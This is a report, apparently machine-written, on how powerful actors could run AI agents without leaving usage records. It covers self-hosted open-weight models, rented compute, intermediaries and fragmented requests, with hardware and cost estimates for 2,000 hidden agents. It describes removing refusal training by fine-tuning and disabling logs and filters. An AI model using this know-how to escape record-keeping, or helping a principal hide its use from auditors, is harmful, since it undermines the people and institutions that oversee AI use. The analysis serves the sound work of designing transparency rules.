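# Evading AI usage transparency through open weights, local compute and intermediaries

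## What a usage record shows, and four ways it can fail

AI usage transparency is the idea that people with power, such as ministers, agency heads and company executives, should have to account for what they direct AI systems to do. Laws and proposals of this kind mostly depend on a usage record, which shows who used a model, when, and for what, either as full text or as a summary. Somebody has to make that record, keep it and hand it over to overseers. People evade transparency by arranging the work so that one of those steps fails, or so that the record overseers receive contains nothing useful.

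Suppose the head of a government agency wants 2,000 AI agents to work for ninety days on a project that a disclosure law covers, without any overseer learning of it. An AI agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. The agency head is the principal, the person whose instructions the agents carry out. The overseers might be a legislative committee, an auditor or a court. If the agents run around the clock, they will work for 180,000 agent-days, or 4.32 million hours. Whether anyone outside the agency learns of the project depends on who is in a position to observe and record that work.

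### From instruction to output

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training before the model is used. To use the model, someone copies the weights into the memory of specialised chips and feeds in text, and the chips calculate a reply. This calculation is called inference. An agent repeats this process in a loop. A controlling program sends the model an instruction, the model replies with a tool request, such as a database query, and the program runs the query and sends back the result. The loop continues until the task is finished. One continuous session is called a stream, so 2,000 agents working at once amount to roughly 2,000 streams.

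Who can observe a model's use depends on where its weights are. Many of the strongest models run on machines owned or rented by a provider, a company that sells access to the models. The agency sends text to the provider and gets text back, perhaps through an intermediary such as a cloud marketplace or a reseller. But anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so the agency could do its own inference, on its own chips or on chips rented from a cloud host.

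| Party | What it could record | What it usually cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The user's organisation | The order, its purpose, who gave it, the full text | Very little, but it may have a motive to keep no record |
| Intermediary | Its customer's account and payments, sometimes the requests it forwards | Who stands behind the customer |
| Provider | The account, the time, the volume, and the text if it stores text | Who stands behind the account, and what the whole project is for |
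| Cloud host | The customer's identity, the type of workload, the amount of computing | What the agents read and wrote |
| Chip | How hard it worked and, with added features, a signed statement of what it was running | The person and the purpose |

The provider can see more of the agency's usage than anyone else outside the agency. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a conceptual paper on how to monitor agents, notes that whoever runs a model can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while the owner of an outside tool sees only the requests that reach that tool. But the provider may not keep what it sees. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documentation of four large vendors as of May 2026. All four meter the text of every request and tie it to an authenticated account, but they differ in how long they keep the content. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for thirty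 days by default and lets some customers arrange for it to keep none, while Google's standard period is ninety days. If the text were kept for thirty days, an auditor who arrived on the last day of the agency's project would find that the first two months of it had been deleted. Billing totals are probably kept longer, but they show only volume.

Providers have ordinary reasons for deleting text, chiefly to protect their customers' privacy and trade secrets. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that a provider can screen requests for abuse as they arrive without storing them. A project that passed the screen would leave no text to read afterwards.

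A cloud host that only rents out machines knows less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such companies should keep records for regulators, and that non-confidential information they mostly hold already would reveal a workload's type and how much computing it used. It adds that a host could not check particular code or data without looking at them directly, although newer hardware techniques might change this. The host could therefore tell an auditor that a tenant had run a large model for ninety days, but not whether the agents had been drafting tax guidance or compiling files on journalists.

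### Why overseers want the record

Large undertakings used to need many people, any of whom might tell others about them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, argues that those who tried to seize power illegitimately needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, any of whom could refuse, and that advanced AI could do the work of those people instead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, adds that human helpers leave paper trails, and that a small group with very capable AI, in the extreme case one planning a coup, would need fewer helpers. Both arguments are about what could happen and rest on no documented case.

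Better evidence that staff matter as witnesses comes from a neighbouring field, occupational fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories and attributes 55% of tips to employees. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), citing the same report, says that some 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip. Together, these figures suggest that an employee's tip exposed a little under a quarter of the cases. That share will not transfer directly to covert government projects, because they differ from embezzlement and the sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered. Detection was also slow, with the typical fraud running for twelve months before anyone detected it, about four times as long as the agency head needs.

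*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the people likely to know about undeclared large-scale AI use, including the engineers who contribute to it, the officials who order it and the staff who manage the computing cluster. Where the hardware itself is secret, the list also includes construction and security workers, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. Almost everyone on the list knows about the machinery. The list doesn't include the analysts, clerks and lawyers who would once have done the project's actual work and understood its purpose, because AI agents have replaced them. If the agency buys access to a hosted model, it also has fewer potential witnesses among the people around the machinery, because most of them work for the provider and see the agency as one customer among a great many.

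A usage record can fill part of this gap. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents, unlike human staff, can automatically produce detailed records of their own activity if their designers build them that way. A good log is more exact than a clerk's memory, but it has no effect until somebody with the right to read it does so, whereas a clerk can refuse an order or call a journalist without being asked. Anthropic tries to preserve refusal as well, by asking Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires. That safeguard holds only while the model stays as its developer trained it, and Ansari reports that a person who controls the weights can train such behaviour out.

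Keeping records also puts privacy at risk. If agents come to handle much of a person's life, their logs will amount to a file on that person, and *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or providers could use the logs for unjustified surveillance. The paper proposes matching the detail of the record to the risk of the activity. A disclosure law aimed at agency heads fits that proposal better than one aimed at everybody. But the proposal also rules out requiring every provider to keep everything forever, which leaves room for evasion.

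### Four failures

The simplest failure is that no record is made. The agency runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, with no provider or host involved. Ansari concludes that there is no shared means of monitoring such inference on a machine with no network supervisor. The agency could still keep a log, but the person with the authority to order one doesn't want it.

In another case, the record covers the machine but not the use. The agency, or a company acting for it, rents computing power and installs an open-weight model there. The host's invoices may be accurate to the minute, but they show only the tenant, the number of chips and the length of time. An overseer can tell from them that someone ran a large computing job, but not what it was for. If the tenant is a shell company, the overseer can't be sure who ran it either.

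A complete record can also name the wrong person. If the agency sends its requests to a hosted model through an intermediary, the provider's log shows the intermediary's account. Ansari describes what the large vendors operate as authenticated account identity, which falls short of a full know-your-customer (KYC) check, where the vendor must verify who the customer is. A login shows that someone holds valid credentials, but not whom they are working for. An auditor searching the provider's files for the agency's name would find nothing, even though the files might contain the whole project.

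Finally, the record may be scattered. The user splits a project into thousands of small requests that each look harmless, and possibly sends them to several providers. Every request is recorded, even under the user's real name, but nobody has linked the records, that is, established that they belong to the same person or project. Financial regulators have long faced this problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites the US commodities regulator, the CFTC, which collects identifying information on traders above a set size so that it can add up their dealings across accounts and brokers. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly recommends standard reporting across cloud hosts, so that AI developers can't escape a rule by dividing their work among several hosts.

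These failures can occur together, and a careful evader would probably want more than one. They still need separate treatment because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Longer retention would help an auditor piece together fragmented records, but it would not help if a machine never kept a log. Strict identity checks would expose the customer behind an intermediary, but they would not show a cloud host what its tenant's agents were doing.

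### Hiding from a provider, and hiding from the state

The agency head could be in either of two positions, and which one matters more than any technical detail. In the first, the agency uses a hosted model from an honest provider that keeps its own logs, enforces its own terms and will answer a lawful demand. To evade oversight, the agency has to get the provider to record something misleading, or too little. The provider could help the overseers, and better practices on its part make evasion harder.

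As the operator, the agency runs the model and controls the logging software. It can switch the software off, edit its output or show inspectors a different machine. This lets it hide its usage from the other parts of the state that are supposed to supervise it. Private companies can be in the same position. An AI developer that uses its own model internally is user, provider and sometimes host at once, so no outsider has a copy of the usage records. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that a large technology company should not escape scrutiny by classing its usage as internal.

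Ansari argues that most writing on the governance of inference assumes, without saying so, a cooperative operator that reports honestly and applies the filters it says it applies. This assumption matters because none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey rates as adequate against an operator with a state's resources. That is mostly because usage meters, content filters and account limits are features of commercial platforms, which an operator with its own machines does not use. Evidence against such an operator has to come from something it does not fully control, such as its suppliers, staff or chips, or the effects of its work on the outside world.

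A tenant who rents bare computing power is a customer of the cloud host, which checks the tenant's identity and meters its computing use. But the tenant operates the model itself and decides what the log contains. Rented hardware can therefore produce reliable billing records without any reliable record of how the model was used.

### Thresholds that count training

Several governments have written rules based on how much computing a developer used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Ansari lists three. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this rule is in force. US Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until it was revoked. The UK has a non-statutory code with comparable benchmarks. None of the three thresholds imposes duties on inference, so running 2,000 agents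 would not trigger them.

This finding rests on only three instruments, one of them binding, and it concerns thresholds rather than AI law as a whole. The EU Act separately requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to keep logs. The finding is easy to check against the EU presumption, which applies when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That condition does not depend on how many agents are used, how long they run, who directs them or for what purpose, so the result is the same whether the agency head uses two agents or 2,000. Any duty that follows falls on the model's developer, who may never have heard of the agency.

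The design made sense when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations that largely determined what a model could do. Ansari describes how those computations now determine less of what a model can do, because developers and users get more out of it by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or placing it in a loop with tools. In the survey's hypothetical example, a capability would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but a model with a hundredth of the training might match it by doing more work at inference. These figures are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, a model below every threshold could still serve the agency well.

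A disclosure law for the agency head would therefore need its own trigger, based on streams, hours or purposes, and a party able to observe whatever it counts. Hardware offers only limited help so far. Ansari's companion survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that most chip-level mechanisms are designed with training in mind and that no comprehensive framework yet exists for governing inference compute. Monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, but Ansari expects these patterns to become harder to tell apart as the methods converge.

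## Running open-weight models on private hardware

An agency head who wants to avoid providers altogether needs a copy of a capable model and machines to run it on. Developers of open-weight models supply the copy. A developer can observe much of how people use its model before it publishes the weights, but almost nothing once the files are on somebody else's machine, and it cannot take them back.

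### Before, during and after the download

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer has the only copy and can offer the model as a hosted service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) favours this approach because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its safeguards or plans. Using the model at that stage creates the same records as using any other hosted model, but the agency can avoid them by waiting until the weights are published.

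The weights then go onto a public hosting platform, which can log the account, network address and time of each download. Developers often ask for contact details and agreement to an acceptable-use policy as well. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and MIT, examined these steps in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study of how to enforce laws against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. They conclude that such steps can record who obtains a model but cannot constrain what that person does with it. The person on record may not be the eventual user, because a contractor could download the files and pass them on. One download is also enough for all 2,000 agents, since the agency can copy the files onto as many machines as it has.

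When an agency runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, its requests stay on its own machines instead of passing through a provider's, so the developer has no record of them. The weights contain no program that could contact the developer, and the software that runs them can work without an internet connection. If a developer built a reporting function into that software, the agency could remove it or use different software. Outside services would still receive any requests the agents sent them, such as web searches, but a project that works only from the agency's own files would send none.

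*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial reason to play the problem down, so its admission is more credible than the same statement from a critic.

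### Recall, filters and modified copies

When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. A developer can make a model harder to find by removing it from its official page, but existing copies keep working. Tse and colleagues point out that an update, too, helps only users who choose to install it.

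AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) counts it among the benefits of open weights that no provider can change or retire a model once it is in use. This permanence is also useful to a concealed project. A provider that grew suspicious of a hosted customer could close the account on day forty of a ninety-day project, but no provider can cut off an agency that runs its own copy of the model.

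Most of the safeguards around a hosted model are separate programs, such as filters that check requests before the model receives them and replies before the customer does. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for the user to disable. The same is true of logging software, so a developer cannot ensure that a released model keeps an accurate log against the wishes of the person running it, unless the hardware enforces the log.

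The remaining safeguard is the behaviour that training has put into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this behaviour easily, and that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models. People usually reverse it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident, so an agency that only wanted to teach a model its forms and procedures might also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

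Modified copies are also harder to oversee. The developer's published safety tests were run on the original model, and the results may not hold for a copy that someone else has retrained. Even an auditor who got into the agency's server room and found a familiar model name there would learn little from it about how the agents behaved.

### What the evader gives up

To get this privacy, the agency has to use a less capable model, because the strongest models are closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most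 recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag, and the four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

The result depends a good deal on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. They used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so Kimi K2.6 counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under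 the first test but not the second.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its stricter figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach open-weight models through third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded version. An agency running its own copy competently would avoid this problem.

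In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography, with difficulty ranging from technically minded novice to specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. In one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. In its internal tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

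Some other estimates are shorter than these, and some are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements by METR, a research group that tests the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. In the newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier closed-model scores.

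| Date | Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro against leading US models, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task that agents complete | 4.4 months |
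| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Days to reach earlier closed-model scores | 93 days |

A lag in months can hide a large gap in ability. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 47 on a widely used index where the leading closed model scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026). When a closed laboratory releases a much better model, the gap in ability opens immediately, but the lag in days starts from zero. This is probably also why *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed an earlier Kimi model significantly below the newest closed models when most estimates put the lag at a few months. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are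 losing access to rented chips and closed laboratories have made it harder to train on their models' output. This is a forecast in a news report, and Raschka's later figure does not yet support it.

### When a lag of months matters

Suppose the agency wants its AI agents to read case files, draft letters and compile dossiers. If a closed model can do that work today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it within the year, and will remain able to. The lag then delays the agency only once, at the start, and not at all if open-weight models can already do the work. They may well already be able to do much of the clerical and analytical work in a covert government project, although none of these studies tested such work directly.

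The lag remains a disadvantage when the project has to beat opponents who use the newest models. AISI describes the months of delay as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. An agency trying to break into a network that such a defender protects would be behind for as long as the contest lasted. Slow defenders benefit less from the window. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

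A model's lag matters more for long tasks than for short ones. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon of closed models doubles every *D* months and open-weight models are *L* months behind, the closed horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag and a doubling time of 5.5 months, a rough estimate of the ratio is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the best closed model had a twelve-hour horizon, an open-weight model's would be about seven hours, or about four and a half with CAISI's eight-month lag.

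The agency could compensate for a weaker model by splitting the work into shorter pieces and checking it more often. If people do the checking, more people learn of the project. A weaker model can therefore reduce secrecy as well as quality, even though the agency chose it for secrecy.

These estimates all concern the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits them to well-resourced users. A government agency may have those resources. An organisation with only a few consumer graphics cards would be further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. The number of agents that hidden machines could support is a separate constraint.

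Money is less of an obstacle. In AISI's comparison of advertised prices, 100 million tokens (word fragments) of work in its simulated networks cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agency with its own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead, so these prices are only a rough guide to its costs.

### How much self-hosted use exists

Nobody knows how many people run models on their own machines, but researchers have counted some of the machines that are visible from the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines. Over 293 days, the two companies found 175,108 servers in 130 countries running one popular program for self-hosting models.

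The scanners detected 36% of these servers only once, while the 13% that they detected more than a hundred times accounted for nearly 76% of all detections. About 5,000 capable servers were reachable 87% of the time on average. About 48% of all the servers advertised that their models could call tools, which is a basic requirement for agents. Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, whereas one open-weight model in Epoch AI's index has 235 billion.

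The figure of 175,108 may count some machines more than once, because home internet connections often change address, but it is far too low as a count of self-hosted models. The program accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the operator changes a setting, so the scan found only servers that people had opened to the internet, on purpose or by mistake. It missed every server behind a firewall, every machine with no connection and everyone who used different software. Nobody knows what share of self-hosted models are exposed, so the count can't be reliably scaled up to a total.

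The sample is also skewed away from agencies trying to hide their AI use. It contains many small, casual or careless operators, and such an agency would try to be none of those. The scan could show which models were installed on the servers it found, but not who was sending requests, how many, or why. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. Classifying the network also doesn't establish who owns the server. If an address belongs to a home internet company, an investigator still has to get the subscriber's name from that company.

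Download counts are also a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, and a single download may be copied to a thousand machines. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b show that the model is popular, but an auditor could learn little from them about whether a particular agency uses it.

### Registers, fingerprints and indirect signals

Stricter download registration would require the platform to verify who is requesting the weights. An auditor who found the agency on the register could ask where it kept its copy and what it used it for. This would help with an organisation that was careless or had not yet decided to hide anything, but not with one that got its copy from someone else. It would also register very many students, researchers and companies to catch a few people who have strong reasons to avoid registering.

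Investigators use fingerprinting to try to identify the model from which another was derived. A fine-tuned copy keeps much of its parent's structure, so an investigator can look for similarities between the two models' files or, without the files, may find them in the outputs. Casper and colleagues list fingerprinting among the unsolved technical problems of open-weight models. For now, researchers rely heavily on what hosting platforms display, such as download counts and the parent model that an uploader names. Mai and colleagues cite a study that used public platforms to identify 35,000 model variants capable of producing non-consensual images of individuals. They also warn that many platform signals are self-reported, easy to falsify, and lost when people move to private channels.

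That study worked because people had published the variants for others to use, and the agency has no reason to publish its own. A fingerprint would become useful once a raid or leak had given an investigator the agency's files. It could then disprove a denial by showing that the agency had run a particular model, but it would not reveal what the agency had used the model for. A watermark in the model's output might reveal more, but only if the output left the agency.

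Hosted models offer another possible source of evidence. Providers can see what people try to do with their services, and SentinelLABS notes that providers have reported criminal and state-backed groups using them for phishing, disinformation and intrusion. Overseers could assume that people do similar things with open-weight models and look for the results. A staged release would help, because early hosted use would show what people try to do with a particular model. But the people with the strongest reasons to hide are the most likely to avoid hosted services, so the evidence would be least representative of the users overseers most need to know about. No published estimate of private use seems to rest on such evidence. It can suggest what to look for, but it cannot show an auditor where a particular agency is running a model.

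### The dispute over restricting release

If little can be done after a model is downloaded, the alternative is to prevent the download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The argument extends to usage transparency, because each release permanently lets anyone use AI up to that model's level of ability without a provider. No later law can reverse this, so the decision to release is the last chance to secure a record of use.

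Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that restriction can reduce what overseers see. He argues that people who cannot get the models they want by approved routes will turn to informal channels and to foreign providers outside Western rules. He cites the smuggling of export-controlled chips and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence of staff using prohibited public AI tools. This evidence shows that people get round bans. The survey is weaker evidence that they move to places without records, because public AI tools usually have providers that can keep logs. Chip smuggling is more relevant, but it concerns hardware. The displacement that Gomes describes is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it for open weights.

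Gomes's argument also applies more to ordinary users than to the agency head. He expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep much of the demand where auditors could see it, but concedes that people determined to evade oversight would still go elsewhere. An agency that wants no record of its AI use would refuse the monitored service whether or not open weights were legal.

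Supporters of openness have a stronger argument, which is that the models are already out. Many of the leading ones come from China, and a ban in one country would not stop people elsewhere from publishing or copying them. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A ban only in the US would remove the weaker model and leave evaders with the better one. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

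Advocates of restriction can answer that models already released will fall behind newer ones. If every developer stopped publishing weights today and closed models kept to the doubling time in Mozilla's figures, then in a year the best closed model would handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open-weight model could. Such a ban would be very hard to achieve, and the trend may not hold. A successful ban would keep future abilities on machines whose operators could keep records, but people could still use existing copies to produce dossiers and tax letters.

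People also disagree about whom openness helps. Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

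Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders examine a model for flaws, keep sensitive data on the owner's premises, and spread power beyond a few firms and countries. Examining a model, however, does not show what a particular agency does with it. Protecting sensitive data is a good reason to run models privately, so private use is not a sign of concealment, but dishonest agencies can use the same reason as an excuse. The spread of power is the hardest point for advocates of restriction to answer. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies can use them internally with no outside record, and they are among the powerful actors that a disclosure law is meant to reach.

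On balance, restriction looks like a poor tool for exposing projects that an agency could run today. The case for it is stronger for models with dangerous new abilities, because even a delay of some months helps defenders. Neither side offers a way to see what happens on a private machine. Gomes suggests looking for one in hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running.

### What the EU AI Act still requires

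The EU AI Act places fewer duties on some developers of open-weight models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they are exempt if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Those based outside the EU are then also exempt from appointing a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Publishing the weights alone is not enough to qualify, and a licence that restricts how people may use the model can disqualify the developer.

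The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, whether or not it publishes the weights. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, but several strong open-weight models may fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Gomes identifies a further gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards uses far too little computing power to qualify.

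None of these duties would produce a record of the agency's use. Duties on those who build or use AI systems might, and they apply to downloaded models as well as hosted ones. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless of the model's licence. Its rules for high-risk uses cover parts of policing, migration control and public benefits. Once those rules apply, organisations using such systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and public authorities will have to register most of these uses in an EU database. The agency itself has to make both records. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and an agency head who wanted to hide a project could try to claim that exclusion.

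## How much AI use fits on hidden hardware

The agency's 2,000 agents would fit on about five servers if it could run them as efficiently as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, ran its public service in early 2025. With a larger model, longer tasks and older chips, the agency might need well over a hundred servers. A site of either size would probably be too small for satellites to find.

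### From DeepSeek's figures to five servers

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, the specialised chips that run the model. It can serve hundreds of streams at once because each time the GPUs read the model's weights from memory, they can calculate the next token for many streams together. The number of streams a server can support is its total output speed divided by the speed of one stream.

DeepSeek released the necessary figures itself, as Zhidongxi (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, reported at the time. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reprints the company's account, gives 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, from an average of 226.75 servers. Each server held eight H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 chip for the Chinese market. Another copy of the account, Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, adds that the average output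 speed was 20 to 22 tokens a second, which is taken here as the speed of one stream. The calculation has four steps:

1. 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 1.94 million tokens a second for the whole service.
2. 1.94 million ÷ 226.75 servers = about 8,600 tokens a second per server.
3. 8,600 ÷ 21 tokens a second per stream = about 400 streams per server.
4. 2,000 agents ÷ 400 = 5 servers, or 40 GPUs.

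These figures already account for processing users' input, since DeepSeek counted all the servers it used for inference. Over ninety days, 2,000 streams at 21 tokens a second would produce about 327 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek's service produced in two days.

Five servers might be less efficient than DeepSeek's hundreds, because DeepSeek spread its model across many machines to process more sessions together. But hundreds of servers aren't necessary. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a test on 12 servers that LMSYS's engineers say matched the performance of DeepSeek's system.

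*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) for each GPU and its share of the server. Forty GPUs would therefore draw about 52 kW, plus power for cooling. Running them around the clock for ninety days would use 40 × 24 × 90 = 86,400 GPU-hours.

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price the agency would pay $172,800 for the ninety days, or 96 cents per agent per day, and each extra dollar per GPU-hour would add $86,400. Assuming for illustration that servers cost $300,000 each and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the agency could buy the hardware for $1.5 million and power it for about $17,000. Buying would cost almost nine times as much as renting, but the agency would keep the machines and no cloud host would have a rental record.

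### Longer tasks and larger models

DeepSeek's figures come from a service with fairly short sessions, where an average of about 5,000 tokens preceded each token the model produced. An agent's sessions grow much longer because they include every file it reads and every tool result it receives. The server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess them at each step. The cache shares the GPUs' fast memory with the model's weights, so longer sessions leave room for fewer agents.

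Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, built a benchmark called AgentPerf to measure this effect. It replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public software projects, with pauses for tool use. The company's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports a mean input of about 27,000 tokens per request. The benchmark adds agents until replies become too slow. At the lowest service level, three-quarters of requests must run at or above a minimum speed, and 95% must start producing output within ten seconds. The minimum speed is 20 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's announcement and 30 in NVIDIA's account of the results.

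According to NVIDIA, one of its recent GB300 GPUs could support 57.5 agents using the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, while an older H200 could support only 1.4. The agency would therefore need either 35 GB300s (about half of a standard 72-GPU rack) or 1,429 H200s.

Part of that gap comes from how the tests were set up. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system and warns that it may have more room for improvement. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, which reports a separate benchmark, also found that the H200 lacks the memory to serve many agents at once. The H200 could serve a few at a competitive cost, but delays became unreasonable as the number grew and the server moved more of the cache into slower memory.

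*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the benchmark behind that finding, uses even longer sessions, with a median input of 88,000 tokens for DeepSeek V4 models. Eight B300 GPUs ran 384 agent sessions at once, and eight B200s, which have less memory, ran 196. At those loads, the agency would need six B300 servers or eleven B200 servers. These results are not directly comparable with AgentPerf's, because the loads were not the maximum each system could carry at a fixed speed.

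| Basis of estimate | GPU | Agents per GPU | GPUs for 2,000 agents | GPU-hours over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, 2025 | H800 | About 50 | 40 | 86,400 |
| AgentPerf, 2026 | GB300 | 57.5 | 35 | 75,600 |
| AgentX, 2026 | B300 | 48 | 48 | 103,680 |
| AgentX, 2026 | B200 | 24.5 | 88 | 190,080 |
| AgentPerf, 2026 | H200 | 1.4 | 1,429 | About 3.1 million |

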